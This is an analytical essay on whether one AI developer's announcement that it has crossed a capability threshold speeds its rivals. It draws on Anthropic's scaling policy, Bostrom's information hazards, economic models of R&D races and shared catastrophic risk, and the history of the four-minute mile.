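# How one AI developer's crossing of a capability threshold changes what its rivals believe is feasible

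## Capability thresholds and what a rival can learn when one is crossed

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has promised in advance to strengthen its safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, publish these thresholds in safety policies they write themselves. The policies began as voluntary promises. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy institute GovAI, they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

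A threshold counts as crossed when a developer states, or an outside evaluator finds, that a model has reached it or that nobody can rule this out. Governments and the public can take the announcement as a warning, and rival developers can also take it as evidence about what they could build. A rival may conclude that the capability is attainable, that it is near, or that a certain method works, and may reach it sooner as a result. If the rival was already making good progress, the announcement may change little. The two cases look much alike from outside because in both the rival succeeds after the announcement.

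### How a threshold works

For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026). A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, where the model would take the place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

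Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause and the trend pointing to further acceleration. Double means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

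Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, but one similar to its other thresholds might be the ability to find an unknown flaw in well-defended software and turn it into a working attack without an expert's help.

The developer decides whether it has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, make the final determination. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose. An outside reviewer must examine the report if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewer publishes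 comments but cannot overturn the decision.

A rival should draw only limited conclusions from a crossing, because the developer that judges whether a threshold has been crossed has an interest in the result and can rewrite the definition. Anthropic revised its wording for novel weapons in May 2026 and for automated research in July. A crossing also doesn't always mean that anyone has observed the dangerous ability. Under the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, so a crossing might mean only that the company could no longer make that case. Under the current automated-research threshold, a crossing can be based on what the company expects.

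Under the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If announcing the crossing helps rivals catch up, it also shortens the time that Anthropic has promised to spend on safety.

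### What the news can contain

A credible crossing is at least an existence proof, meaning evidence that something can be done, whether or not it shows how. It bears on a rival's feasibility belief, which is the probability the rival assigns to attaining a capability with the resources and time it has. But the rival may not learn what resources the capability required. Anthropic may withhold technical details of its models and training methods from the public report, and its outside reviewers may not disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. A smaller company could therefore learn that the capability exists and remain quite unsure whether it could afford to reproduce it.

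A crossing also helps rivals estimate when they might reach the capability themselves. A rival that usually runs eight months behind the leader can roughly guess its own date, although the guess will be poor if the leader kept the model private for some time before announcing it. Some announcements reveal how the leader reached the capability, in detail ranging from a remark that more computing power was enough to a full description of the training. A rival may also learn how valuable or urgent the capability is from the attention it receives, the safeguards around it, or demand from customers and governments.

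The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out a vocabulary for much of this before the present AI companies existed in anything like their current form. An information hazard, as Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of Bostrom's classes fit the case of a rival developer:

- An *idea hazard* arises when a general idea creates risk without any detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom places the existence proof here too: the mere demonstration that something is possible can make it likelier that someone will succeed in replicating it.
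- A *data hazard* comes from specific content, such as a blueprint. In AI this would be a training recipe, a piece of code, or the numerical weights that make up a finished model.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something already known. There are countless ways to do harm and most lead nowhere, so an adversary who learns which of them worries the experts has a much shorter search.

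This scheme has no separate class for information about timing, although a developer planning its next year may care mostly about that. Bostrom also points out that someone who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. A conspicuous gap in a risk report could therefore stir a competitor's interest. *Information Hazards* is a catalogue, and Bostrom expressly declined to estimate how common or how serious these harms are. It establishes that an existence proof can help a rival, but finding out how much it helps requires evidence from cases.

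### Why a rival might succeed soon afterwards

If a rival produces a comparable result within a year of the announcement, there are at least five possible explanations, and several may be true at once.

After one developer crosses a threshold, a rival that had doubted the capability could be achieved, or achieved soon, may come to believe it is feasible. Its researchers, who had spread their effort over other projects, then concentrate on this one and persist through failures that would earlier have persuaded them to stop. They still have to find the method themselves.

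Rivals may instead have learned how the leader obtained the result, which is method information. A published paper can provide this, but so can a single sentence that rules out most of the candidate approaches. In practice, method information is hard to separate from a changed belief about what is feasible, because a description of a capability often hints at how it was achieved. For example, a leader that reports success after training on a new kind of data also reveals that the data may have helped.

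A rival can also copy the leader's work, which gives it the ability with little or no rediscovery. Bostrom lists several ways that firms and states lose secrets, including spying, reverse-engineering products and hiring away employees. Hiring is especially useful for obtaining tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually pass on by working together. AI developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation needs access to the leader's model, so it can contribute little while that model stays inside the company. Bostrom also conjectures, without offering data, that secrets may leak faster as the gap between leader and follower widens, and that a country may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. If AI behaves the same way, a long lead would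 be hard to hold whatever the leader chose to announce.

Rivals may also have spent more simply because they faced competition. A company that already thought a capability 95 per cent likely to be attainable learns almost nothing about feasibility from seeing it attained. But it does learn that a competitor will soon be selling it, and may move staff and computing power in response. There is some old evidence that rivalry motivates individual researchers. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) cites a survey in which eminent American scientists named rivalry as the most frequent spur to their work after personal curiosity.

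The remaining explanation is a common cause, such as more computing power or published research, that brings several developers to the same result separately, without any influence from the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how this works when training costs fall. Cheaper chips and better algorithms let more developers afford a model of a given performance (the access effect) and also give each developer higher performance for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spender therefore reaches a new capability first, and the others reach it later, in order of budget.

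Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues also cite estimates that the computation needed for a given result in image classification halved every nine months, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, these rates cut the cost of a result about thirteenfold in two years. A rival with a thirteenth of the leader's budget would then match the leader's result two years later, even without having heard of it. This calculation assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone shares in the improvements. Both assumptions favour the follower, because leaders have raised their spending and may keep their best algorithms to themselves. Even so, in this model the rest of the field matches the leader after a delay, which is the same pattern we would see if the leader's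 announcement had influenced its rivals.

### Simultaneous discovery

Historians and sociologists of science were arguing about common causes long before AI companies existed. "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Bell and Gray both claimed the telephone. The list seemed to support the view that inventions are inevitable.

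Robert Merton, the sociologist who did most to develop the idea, called such cases "multiples". He argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. In a 1961 paper discussed in the online essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. One supporting example is Henry Cavendish's unpublished work, since others later made many of the same discoveries without knowing of his.

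Two years later Merton added a condition that people who cite the idea tend to omit. If the number of competent people working on a problem falls far enough, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable". Nobody knows how many people are needed to make a solution likely within a given time, because historians of multiple discoveries count the scientists who succeeded and usually have no record of those who worked on the same problem and failed. The condition matters for AI because there are few frontier developers, though each employs many researchers and has enormous resources.

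Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often researchers make the same discovery independently, which a list of striking examples cannot show. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in a single database before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins involved independent discovery. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies a chance of about 2.5 per cent that someone else will publish a given project first. If the chance that another person makes a discovery is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody else makes it in twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. For example, during the Cold War, one Harvard mathematician had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before learning from a Soviet colleague that scientists there had done a great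 deal of work on such problems.

These are averages over ordinary papers, however, and Clancy finds that discoveries people can recognise as important in advance attract far more competitors. In one dataset, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of discovery is 10 per cent, a figure Clancy supposes for illustration, the probability that a discovery stays unmade for twenty years drops to 12 per cent. Dangerous AI capabilities are surely like the popular proteins, since developers name them in published policies years before any model has them. But even at 10 per cent a year, the chance of a second discovery within six months is only about 5 per cent. If AI developers follow one another within months, then either the field is much more crowded and evenly matched than that rate implies, or the leader's result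 contributes to the follower's.

A scientist who learns that someone else has solved a problem usually drops it because the credit has already been taken, which makes later rediscovery hard to observe. An AI company, by contrast, has a strong reason to keep working after a competitor succeeds, because it cannot sell the competitor's model.

### Two opposed views

On one view, most of what a rival needs to learn is that the capability is possible. Research is a search among many directions, most of them dead ends, and the biggest obstacle is the risk that the whole project will fail. Proof that the capability can be built removes that risk. Hundreds of able people may then start to ask how the leader did it, and managers who would never have funded a speculative project will fund an effort to catch up. A developer that holds this view has reason to worry about rivals learning of its achievements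 as well as its methods, since news of a strong model tends to leak even when the model stays private.

The contrary view is that capable rivals already expect the result and lack only the money, the engineering skill, or the months that a large training run takes. They read the same research, can project the same trends in computing power, and hear the same predictions about AI from their investors and employees. An announcement that a threshold has been crossed confirms what they expected but doesn't directly supply anything they lack. People who hold this view worry much more about stolen weights and departing employees than about such announcements.

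The disagreement turns largely on how obvious the route is and how firmly rivals believed in it. Where everyone knows what to try and expects it to work, news of success adds little. Where success depended on a clever trick, the news creates a desire to follow without supplying the means, and rivals may search for a long time. An existence proof should matter most in between, when rivals could have named the right approach but doubted that it would repay the cost. How much they raise their effort in response also depends on what a success is worth to them, and the arithmetic of that can be made explicit. Whether a real episode fell into this middle region is a historical matter, and four questions help to settle it:

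1. What did the rival believe beforehand? Budgets, forecasts and work already under way are better evidence than what people recalled once they knew the outcome.
2. What was the content of the news? A bare claim of success, a date, a description of the method and a sign of great value ought to produce different reactions.
3. How long was the follow time, meaning the interval between the first developer's demonstration and a rival's comparable result? A very short one is poor evidence of influence, because a rival that matches a large project within weeks had probably begun before the news arrived.
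4. What else could explain the rival's success? Copying, extra money and a common cause each leave traces of their own, such as a defector, a sudden budget increase, or a third developer that reached the same result without having heard of the first.

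## Models of how belief in feasibility changes a rival's effort

In the simplest model of a research project that may be infeasible, a lab assigns probability p to the project being feasible. If the project is feasible, the lab succeeds at a rate of λ per year of effort, so its chance of success in any short period is λ times the length of the period, however long it has already been trying. If the project is infeasible, the lab never succeeds.

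Failure makes the lab less confident. After t years of work a feasible project would remain unsolved with probability exp(−λt), whereas an infeasible one would certainly remain unsolved. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, then gives the lab's new belief:

p·exp(−λt) / (p·exp(−λt) + 1 − p)

After a rival succeeds, a lab's estimate of the probability that the capability is feasible rises to 1, provided that the lab trusts the news and thinks it can do what the rival did. A much smaller company's estimate would stay below 1.

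If λ is 0.5 a year, a feasible project takes two years on average. After two years without success, a sceptical lab's p falls from 0.3 to about 0.14, and a confident lab's falls from 0.9 to about 0.77. A lab's expected rate of success is p times λ. News of a rival's success raises p to 1, so the sceptical lab's expected rate rises about sevenfold, from 0.07 to 0.5 a year, while the confident lab's rises by only about 30 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.5.

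These are changes in what the labs expect. If the project really is feasible, a lab working at full capacity succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year whether or not it has heard the news. The news can shorten the follow time only if it makes the lab work harder or differently.

### When a lab stops and restarts

Suppose success is worth V = 10 and a year's work costs 1, in any unit of money. Under a simple rule, the lab works as long as its expected winnings per year, pλV, exceed that cost.

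| | Sceptical lab | Confident lab |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Belief after two years without success | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Expected winnings per year before the news | 0.68 | 3.84 |
| After the news, if second place is worth 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| After the news, if second place is worth 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, a lab stops once p falls below 0.2. The sceptic reaches that point after about 13 months, so its own failures never lower its p to 0.14. Its p would fall that far only if it also watched another lab of equal ability fail for about eleven months. The confident lab would persist for about seven years.

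When the sceptical lab learns that a rival has crossed the threshold, it resumes work because it now expects to gain 5 a year at a cost of 1. This gives it a 22 per cent chance of succeeding within six months and a 39 per cent chance within a year. Both chances would have been zero if it had stayed idle. The confident lab was already working, so the news won't help it succeed sooner unless it can add people or computing power.

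All this assumes that coming second is worth as much as coming first. If second place is worth only 1.5, the sceptic stays out, because 0.5 × 1.5 is less than the cost. The confident lab stops too, although continuing was worthwhile before the news. In general, the news makes a project more attractive only if the second prize, as a fraction of the first, is larger than the probability the lab previously gave to the project being feasible. A second prize of 5 would bring the sceptic back in. It would make the project less attractive to the confident lab, but that lab would still continue. Second place is probably worth much more in AI, where the follower can sell its own model, than in a race for a patent.

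The simple rule leaves out the value of learning whether further work is worthwhile, which matters whenever one success opens the way to others. The rule is right for a lone lab pursuing a single prize, because each failure lowers the lab's belief, so if this month's work isn't worth the cost, next month's won't be either. But if success would also open up a follow-on project worth another 5, the lab should keep going until p falls below 0.13, and the sceptic would persist for just over two years instead of 13 months. Frontier developers expect each capability to lead to the next, so they should tolerate more failure than the simple rule implies. Fewer of them will have stopped by the time a rival succeeds, so news of that success will have less effect.

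### Learning from other labs' failures

A lab in a field with several competitors also learns from their failures. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that do not know how easy an innovation is. As time passes without success, these firms become pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. For a given belief, each firm tends to spend more when it has more competitors. But the number of firms searching also affects how fast beliefs change, so the model has no general result on whether a more crowded field does more research at a given date.

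If every firm announces its successes immediately, a rival's silence means it has not yet succeeded. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) gives the formula for two such firms, in which exp(−2λt) replaces exp(−λt). The sceptic's belief in feasibility in the example would then fall from 0.3 to 0.14 after one year in which neither firm announces a success, instead of after two years.

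A lab that can learn from other people's experiments has a reason to leave the experiments to them. Economists call this problem strategic experimentation and usually model it with a "two-armed bandit", a choice between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that may never yield anything. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a version in which the risky option, if it is good, yields a return after a random delay. In this model, free-riding leaves the group with too little experimentation in every equilibrium where players act only on their current beliefs. A company that has been waiting for somebody else to bear the cost of the trial will react strongly to a success, and doubt may have had little to do with its earlier inactivity.

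However, a pioneer may continue past the point at which it would have stopped alone, because a success would bring the others back to the risky option. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) sets out two conditions: the pioneer's extra work must make the others more likely to return, and their return must be valuable to the pioneer. Researchers pooling their knowledge might meet both conditions, but AI companies competing for the same customers would often fail the second, since a rival that resumes work is a threat.

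Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, found that players who keep their results private experiment at least as much in equilibrium as players who see each other's results, and may experiment more than is best for the group. Secrecy about failures therefore need not slow a field down. However, like the other work on strategic experimentation, this model has no prize that one player can take from another.

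### Encouragement and discouragement

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, models a race for such a prize in which firms do not know the true success rate and one of them completes an intermediate stage. The other firm is now further behind and less likely to win, but it has also learned that the project may be easier than it had believed. Choi describes this second reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" The other firm's effort can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

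In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) call the two forces the encouragement effect and the competition effect. In their model, two competitors must complete stage A, which may be impossible, and then stage B. Each competitor sees only its own progress, and an organiser decides when to tell them about each other's. The Netflix Prize had a similar structure, with a first progress prize for improving the company's recommendation algorithm by 1 per cent and a final goal of 10 per cent.

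If competitors know that the goal is attainable, a long silence leads each of them to suspect that the other is secretly ahead. If they doubt that it is attainable, the same silence suggests that nobody can do it. They may give up in either case, but doubters need to hear that someone has succeeded, whereas competitors who are sure of the goal work harder if they don't hear it. (Silence can also give away a secret, as Soviet physicists noticed when American papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing.) Bimpikis and colleagues find that the contest organiser sometimes does best by delaying news of progress, and that prizes for intermediate stages are a practical way to get competitors to reveal what they have done.

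The encouragement effect occurs only if rivals still have something to win after one of them succeeds, so it can't occur in a contest that ends with a single breakthrough. Crossing a capability threshold looks more like completing stage A, since stronger models and most of the revenue still lie ahead. On this analysis, it should encourage developers that had doubted the capability was feasible and discourage those that had counted on being first, unless second place is also well rewarded.

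A burst of activity after one firm's move doesn't prove that its rivals have learned that a project is feasible. Several firms may already have thought so and been waiting for costs to fall. Once one commits, the others lose the benefit of waiting and follow, which looks like encouragement even though no firm's belief about feasibility has changed.

### Announcing or concealing a success

Choi assumed that a firm cannot hide its success. Song and Zhao dropped that assumption and reached a different conclusion. In their model, two firms work on a first stage that may be impossible and then on a second stage that is certainly possible. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose its solution for a reward, which it must share if the other firm has also solved it. Disclosure also gives the rival the solution, so both can start on the second stage. A firm that keeps quiet can work on the second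 stage alone but risks losing part of the reward.

The only symmetric equilibrium, in which both firms follow the same plan, has three phases. A firm that succeeds early discloses its success, one that succeeds later conceals it, and one that has found nothing by a certain date quits for good. The later firm conceals its success because its rival's belief has been falling and the rival will soon quit, so waiting may leave it without a competitor. Early in the race the rival is far from quitting, so a successful firm takes the reward while it can. During the concealment phase, a firm can infer from silence only that its rival has not finished the second stage, so beliefs decline more slowly.

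Firms in this model therefore hide a success when revealing it would most encourage a doubting rival. Competition can even reduce the chance that anyone completes the project. When the first stage is likely to be solvable but research is expensive, two firms may both quit early because each fears it has fallen behind, while a single firm would have been more likely to finish.

Several features of the model fit AI poorly. In the model, disclosing a success reveals the method, but an AI developer can announce that it has crossed a threshold without revealing how, so it gives up less of its advantage. Firms in the model also cannot return once they leave. An AI company that has dropped a line of research can resume it when it hears of a success, so concealment keeps it out only temporarily. And a developer that has promised to publish risk reports is not entirely free to stay silent. Still,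 the model gives a reason to be careful with historical cases, because the successes that rivals heard about may be mostly the ones that their owners did not expect to help competitors much.

### Races that carry a shared danger

Competitors in an AI race may share the risk of a disaster, and a rival can react to news by cutting its safety work as well as by spending more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity parameter measures how much a team minds losing to another team's successful AI. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

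With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the model's formulas give no risk if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the danger arises when even the winner is weak. When capabilities are public, it arises whenever the teams are close, because the leader can stay ahead of a close rival only by cutting safety.

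Armstrong and colleagues summarise this as a curse of too much information, but public knowledge is not always riskier than private knowledge. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent with no knowledge, 78 per cent with private knowledge and 67 per cent with public knowledge.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that assumption with a probability of winning. If two states perform at levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 99 per cent when m is 50.

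Public knowledge now leads states that discover a wide capability gap to compete less, and states that discover a narrow one to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect can dominate only when races are highly decisive. In their illustration, which has an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than each rival knowing only its own capability until m reaches about 6, above which it is more dangerous.

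Both models assume that the technology can be built, and the competitors learn only where they stand. Beliefs about feasibility may still matter through m, because Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the competitors understand how effort turns into results. A crossing that also reveals a working route could therefore raise the danger by making further effort more reliable, apart from any effect of revealing who is ahead.

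Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four episodes, including two from 1957. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that year that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States did not give up the race. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. They suggest that American leaders still had to guess at Soviet strength because the boasts came without proof. In the model, a state that thinks it is weak and cannot see its rival's strength takes more risks.

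Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, was by contrast a public demonstration, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. But the American programme already existed, so the four-month interval is weak evidence of how much Sputnik accelerated it. The episodes were also chosen, one for each combination of a narrow or wide gap with private or public information, so they illustrate the model but do not test it.

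### Whether rivals believe a warning

In the models so far, the news is true and the rival believes it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, drops the assumption that the rival believes it. Two competing labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to run a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that warns of danger may be trying to slow its competitor down, so the competitor has reason to suspect that the lab is exaggerating.

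In the model, this leads the labs into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. They fear losing their position, so they set the level of risk at which they would act so high that even compelling warnings do not bring about joint action. It also means that a lab can destroy trust in the labs' shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently.

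A warning that a model has become dangerous is also a claim about what the model can do, so the same suspicion weakens it as an existence proof. Similar doubts arose in 2026 over Anthropic's account of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. In the earlier example, suppose the leader would certainly announce a real success, but would make the same announcement half the time if the project were impossible. The sceptic's belief then rises only from 0.14 to 0.24, instead of to 1, but this modest rise still takes it past the stopping point of 0.2, and the sceptic resumes work. If second place earned the full prize, the sceptic would stay out only if the leader were more than about 63 per cent as likely to announce a false success as a real one.

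A rival can doubt much of a developer's claim to have crossed a capability threshold and still act on it. The competitors best able to verify the crossing are those close behind the leader, but they probably already thought the capability feasible. A distant sceptic would learn far more from the claim if it were true, but is least able to check it.

Belief in the danger may not slow a race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines a "warning shot", a limited disaster that many people expect to frighten developers into cooperating. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything. A warning shot makes developers expect more damage from a catastrophe but doesn't change the reward for winning, so the pressure to be first hardly changes. A developer that thinks it has better odds of a good outcome than its rival speeds up after the warning. This conclusion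 depends on the loser getting almost nothing, and it changes if the disaster is bad enough for governments to impose liability on developers or make the winner share its gains.

### Restraint between rivals that watch each other

Two models from 2026 describe when companies would voluntarily slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose a development speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

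The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. Even if the rival keeps pace, the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable. Each firm would prefer that both slow down, but a firm facing a rival that always races does better to race as well.
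- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not, because slowing down pays for a while even against a rival that never does.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest model for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm that breaks the slowdown can now build a lead of (1 − g) times this delay before the other firm notices and responds. In the middle range of hazards, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3, and a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety, the longest delay that restraint can survive is about 0.61 units of time if the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 if it is 0.6. These are the model's own units and do not convert into months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could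 shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment.

The benefit of transparency depends on firms being willing to match each other's restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion model, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. An early stop by both firms becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

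Both firms in these models know they can reach the next level of capability, so a report on one firm's progress cannot bring back a competitor that had given up. In practice, a disclosure might do so. For example, an evaluator's report could reassure two leading companies that neither has secretly raced ahead, but also show a third company that a project it had abandoned is feasible. Reporting confidentially to the other leaders would reduce this risk if the news did not leak.

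*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, racing labs would slow down as much as they would under a common limit on the share of resources going to research. With everything published, no lab would gain a lead in return for the danger that its research added. In an illustrative simulation with three labs, the limit stretches the period of rapid AI progress from 18 months to 69.

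That result holds only if every developer publishes fully and immediately. A developer that announces a crossing but withholds its method keeps its lead, and the others still have something to gain by racing to catch up.

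## The four-minute mile

On 6 May 1954 Roger Bannister, a 25-year-old medical student, ran the first official mile in under four minutes, finishing in 3:59.4 on a cinder track in Oxford. Forty-six days later John Landy of Australia ran 3:58.0 in Turku, Finland. According to the popular story, runners had believed that the human body could not go so fast, Bannister proved them wrong, and many others soon followed. In *Four minutes, one mile*, a review of a book about the race, Burek (2004) even claimed that Landy's run "proves that the barrier was always psychological, never physiological".

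This is probably the most familiar example of an existence proof at work. Athletics also keeps unusually good records, so we can check it.

### The record, and the runners who followed

The first official mile record, in 1913, was 4:14.4. By 1937 runners had brought it down to 4:06.4, an improvement of about a third of a second a year. Two Swedes, Gunder Hägg and Arne Andersson, then took five seconds off it in three years. Both ran 4:06.2 in July 1942, and Hägg ran 4:04.6 that September. Andersson ran 4:02.6 in 1943 and 4:01.6 in 1944, and Hägg ran 4:01.4 in July 1945. Sweden was neutral in the war, so the two could keep racing each other while the countries at war had largely put athletics aside.

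Nobody improved on Hägg's time, 1.4 seconds over four minutes, for almost nine years. The stall had possible causes other than a mental barrier, although a record stuck so close to four minutes does look like the result of one. The sport's authorities banned Hägg and Andersson in 1946 for accepting money, and the war had killed or injured many of the runners who might have replaced them, as Science of Running's *The Roger Bannister Effect* (2017) points out. The Swedes had also put the record well ahead of its earlier trend. At the pre-war rate, it would have reached four minutes around the beginning of 1957, nearly three years after Bannister's run.

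Only one man, Landy, followed Bannister under four minutes within a year, not the twenty-four that some inspirational websites claim. Three more did so in the same London race on 28 May 1955, three weeks after the anniversary. RunBlogRun gives their times as 3:59.0 for László Tábori of Hungary and 3:59.8 for both Chris Chataway and Brian Hewson of Britain. Including Bannister, two men had broken four minutes by the end of 1954 and five by the end of 1955. Science of Running counts ten within two and a half years of Bannister's run, or by about the end of 1956.

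Wes Santee of Kansas, one of the best-placed rivals, did not break four minutes in those years. He ran 4:02.4 in 1953 and broke the 1,500-metre world record in 1954, but the first American under four minutes was Don Bowden in June 1957, according to Bring Back the Mile's list of national firsts. Landy's mile record of 3:58.0 stood for three years, until Derek Ibbotson of Britain ran 3:57.2 in July 1957.

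Many more runners did eventually break four minutes. The Christian Science Monitor's *A mile and a milestone* (2004) put the total at 964 men by the start of 2004, and Track & Field News' *World Sub-4 Mile Alphabetic Register* (2019) listed 1,569 by May 2019. That is about 40 new men a year between those dates, compared with four a year just after Bannister. By then, runners had known for decades that a four-minute mile was possible.

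### Distances without a famous barrier

If fear of four minutes had held milers back, the mile record should have followed a different pattern from the records at other distances. Science of Running compares several of these records, and the table adds the percentage by which each one improved between the start of its long pause and the end of 1958.

| Distance | Record before the pause | Next broken | Record at end of 1958 | Improvement |
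|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 m | 1:46.6 (1939) | 1955 | 1:45.7 | 0.8% |
| 1,500 m | 3:43.0 (1944) | 1954 | 3:36.0 | 3.1% |
| Mile | 4:01.4 (1945) | 1954 | 3:54.5 | 2.9% |
| 5,000 m | 13:58.2 (1942) | 1954 | 13:35.0 | 2.8% |
| 10,000 m | 29:35.4 (1944) | 1949 | 28:30.4 | 3.7% |

The mile looks quite ordinary beside these other distances. The 5,000 metres even had its own round-number mark, 14 minutes. Hägg was the first man to run under it, and nobody beat his time for nearly twelve years.

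Distance running was already recovering before Bannister broke four minutes, probably because peacetime competition had returned and training had become harder and better planned. Emil Zátopek of Czechoslovakia broke the 10,000 metres record in 1949, and the marathon record fell from about 2 hours 25 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes in 1952. These earlier improvements are hard to fit into the popular story, even though three of the other four records fell only after Bannister's run and he could have inspired runners at every distance.

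The 1,500 metres allows a more direct check, since it is nearly the same race as the mile but has no four-minute barrier. A common rule multiplies a 1,500-metre time by 1.08 to estimate a runner's mile time, so a four-minute mile corresponds to about 3:42.2. If runners had been fit enough for a four-minute mile but afraid of the number, some of them should have been beating 3:42.2 over the shorter distance. None had done so before May 1954. The record was 3:43.0, equivalent to a 4:00.8 mile, and two men had equalled it.

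This rules out a large amount of unused ability but not a small amount. With a multiplier of 1.075, the same 3:43.0 would convert to 3:59.7, and the ratio between the two records varied between about 1.07 and 1.09 in these years. Bannister beat the old mile record by only two seconds, which is within that margin of error.

### What the runners believed beforehand

In his memoir *Twin Tracks*, Bannister called the supposed impossibility of a four-minute mile a myth. As a student of physiology, he thought it preposterous that human performance should stop at 4:01.4 after half a century of improvement. When he ran 4:03.6 in May 1953, he concluded that four minutes was only a question of time and worried that someone else would get there first.

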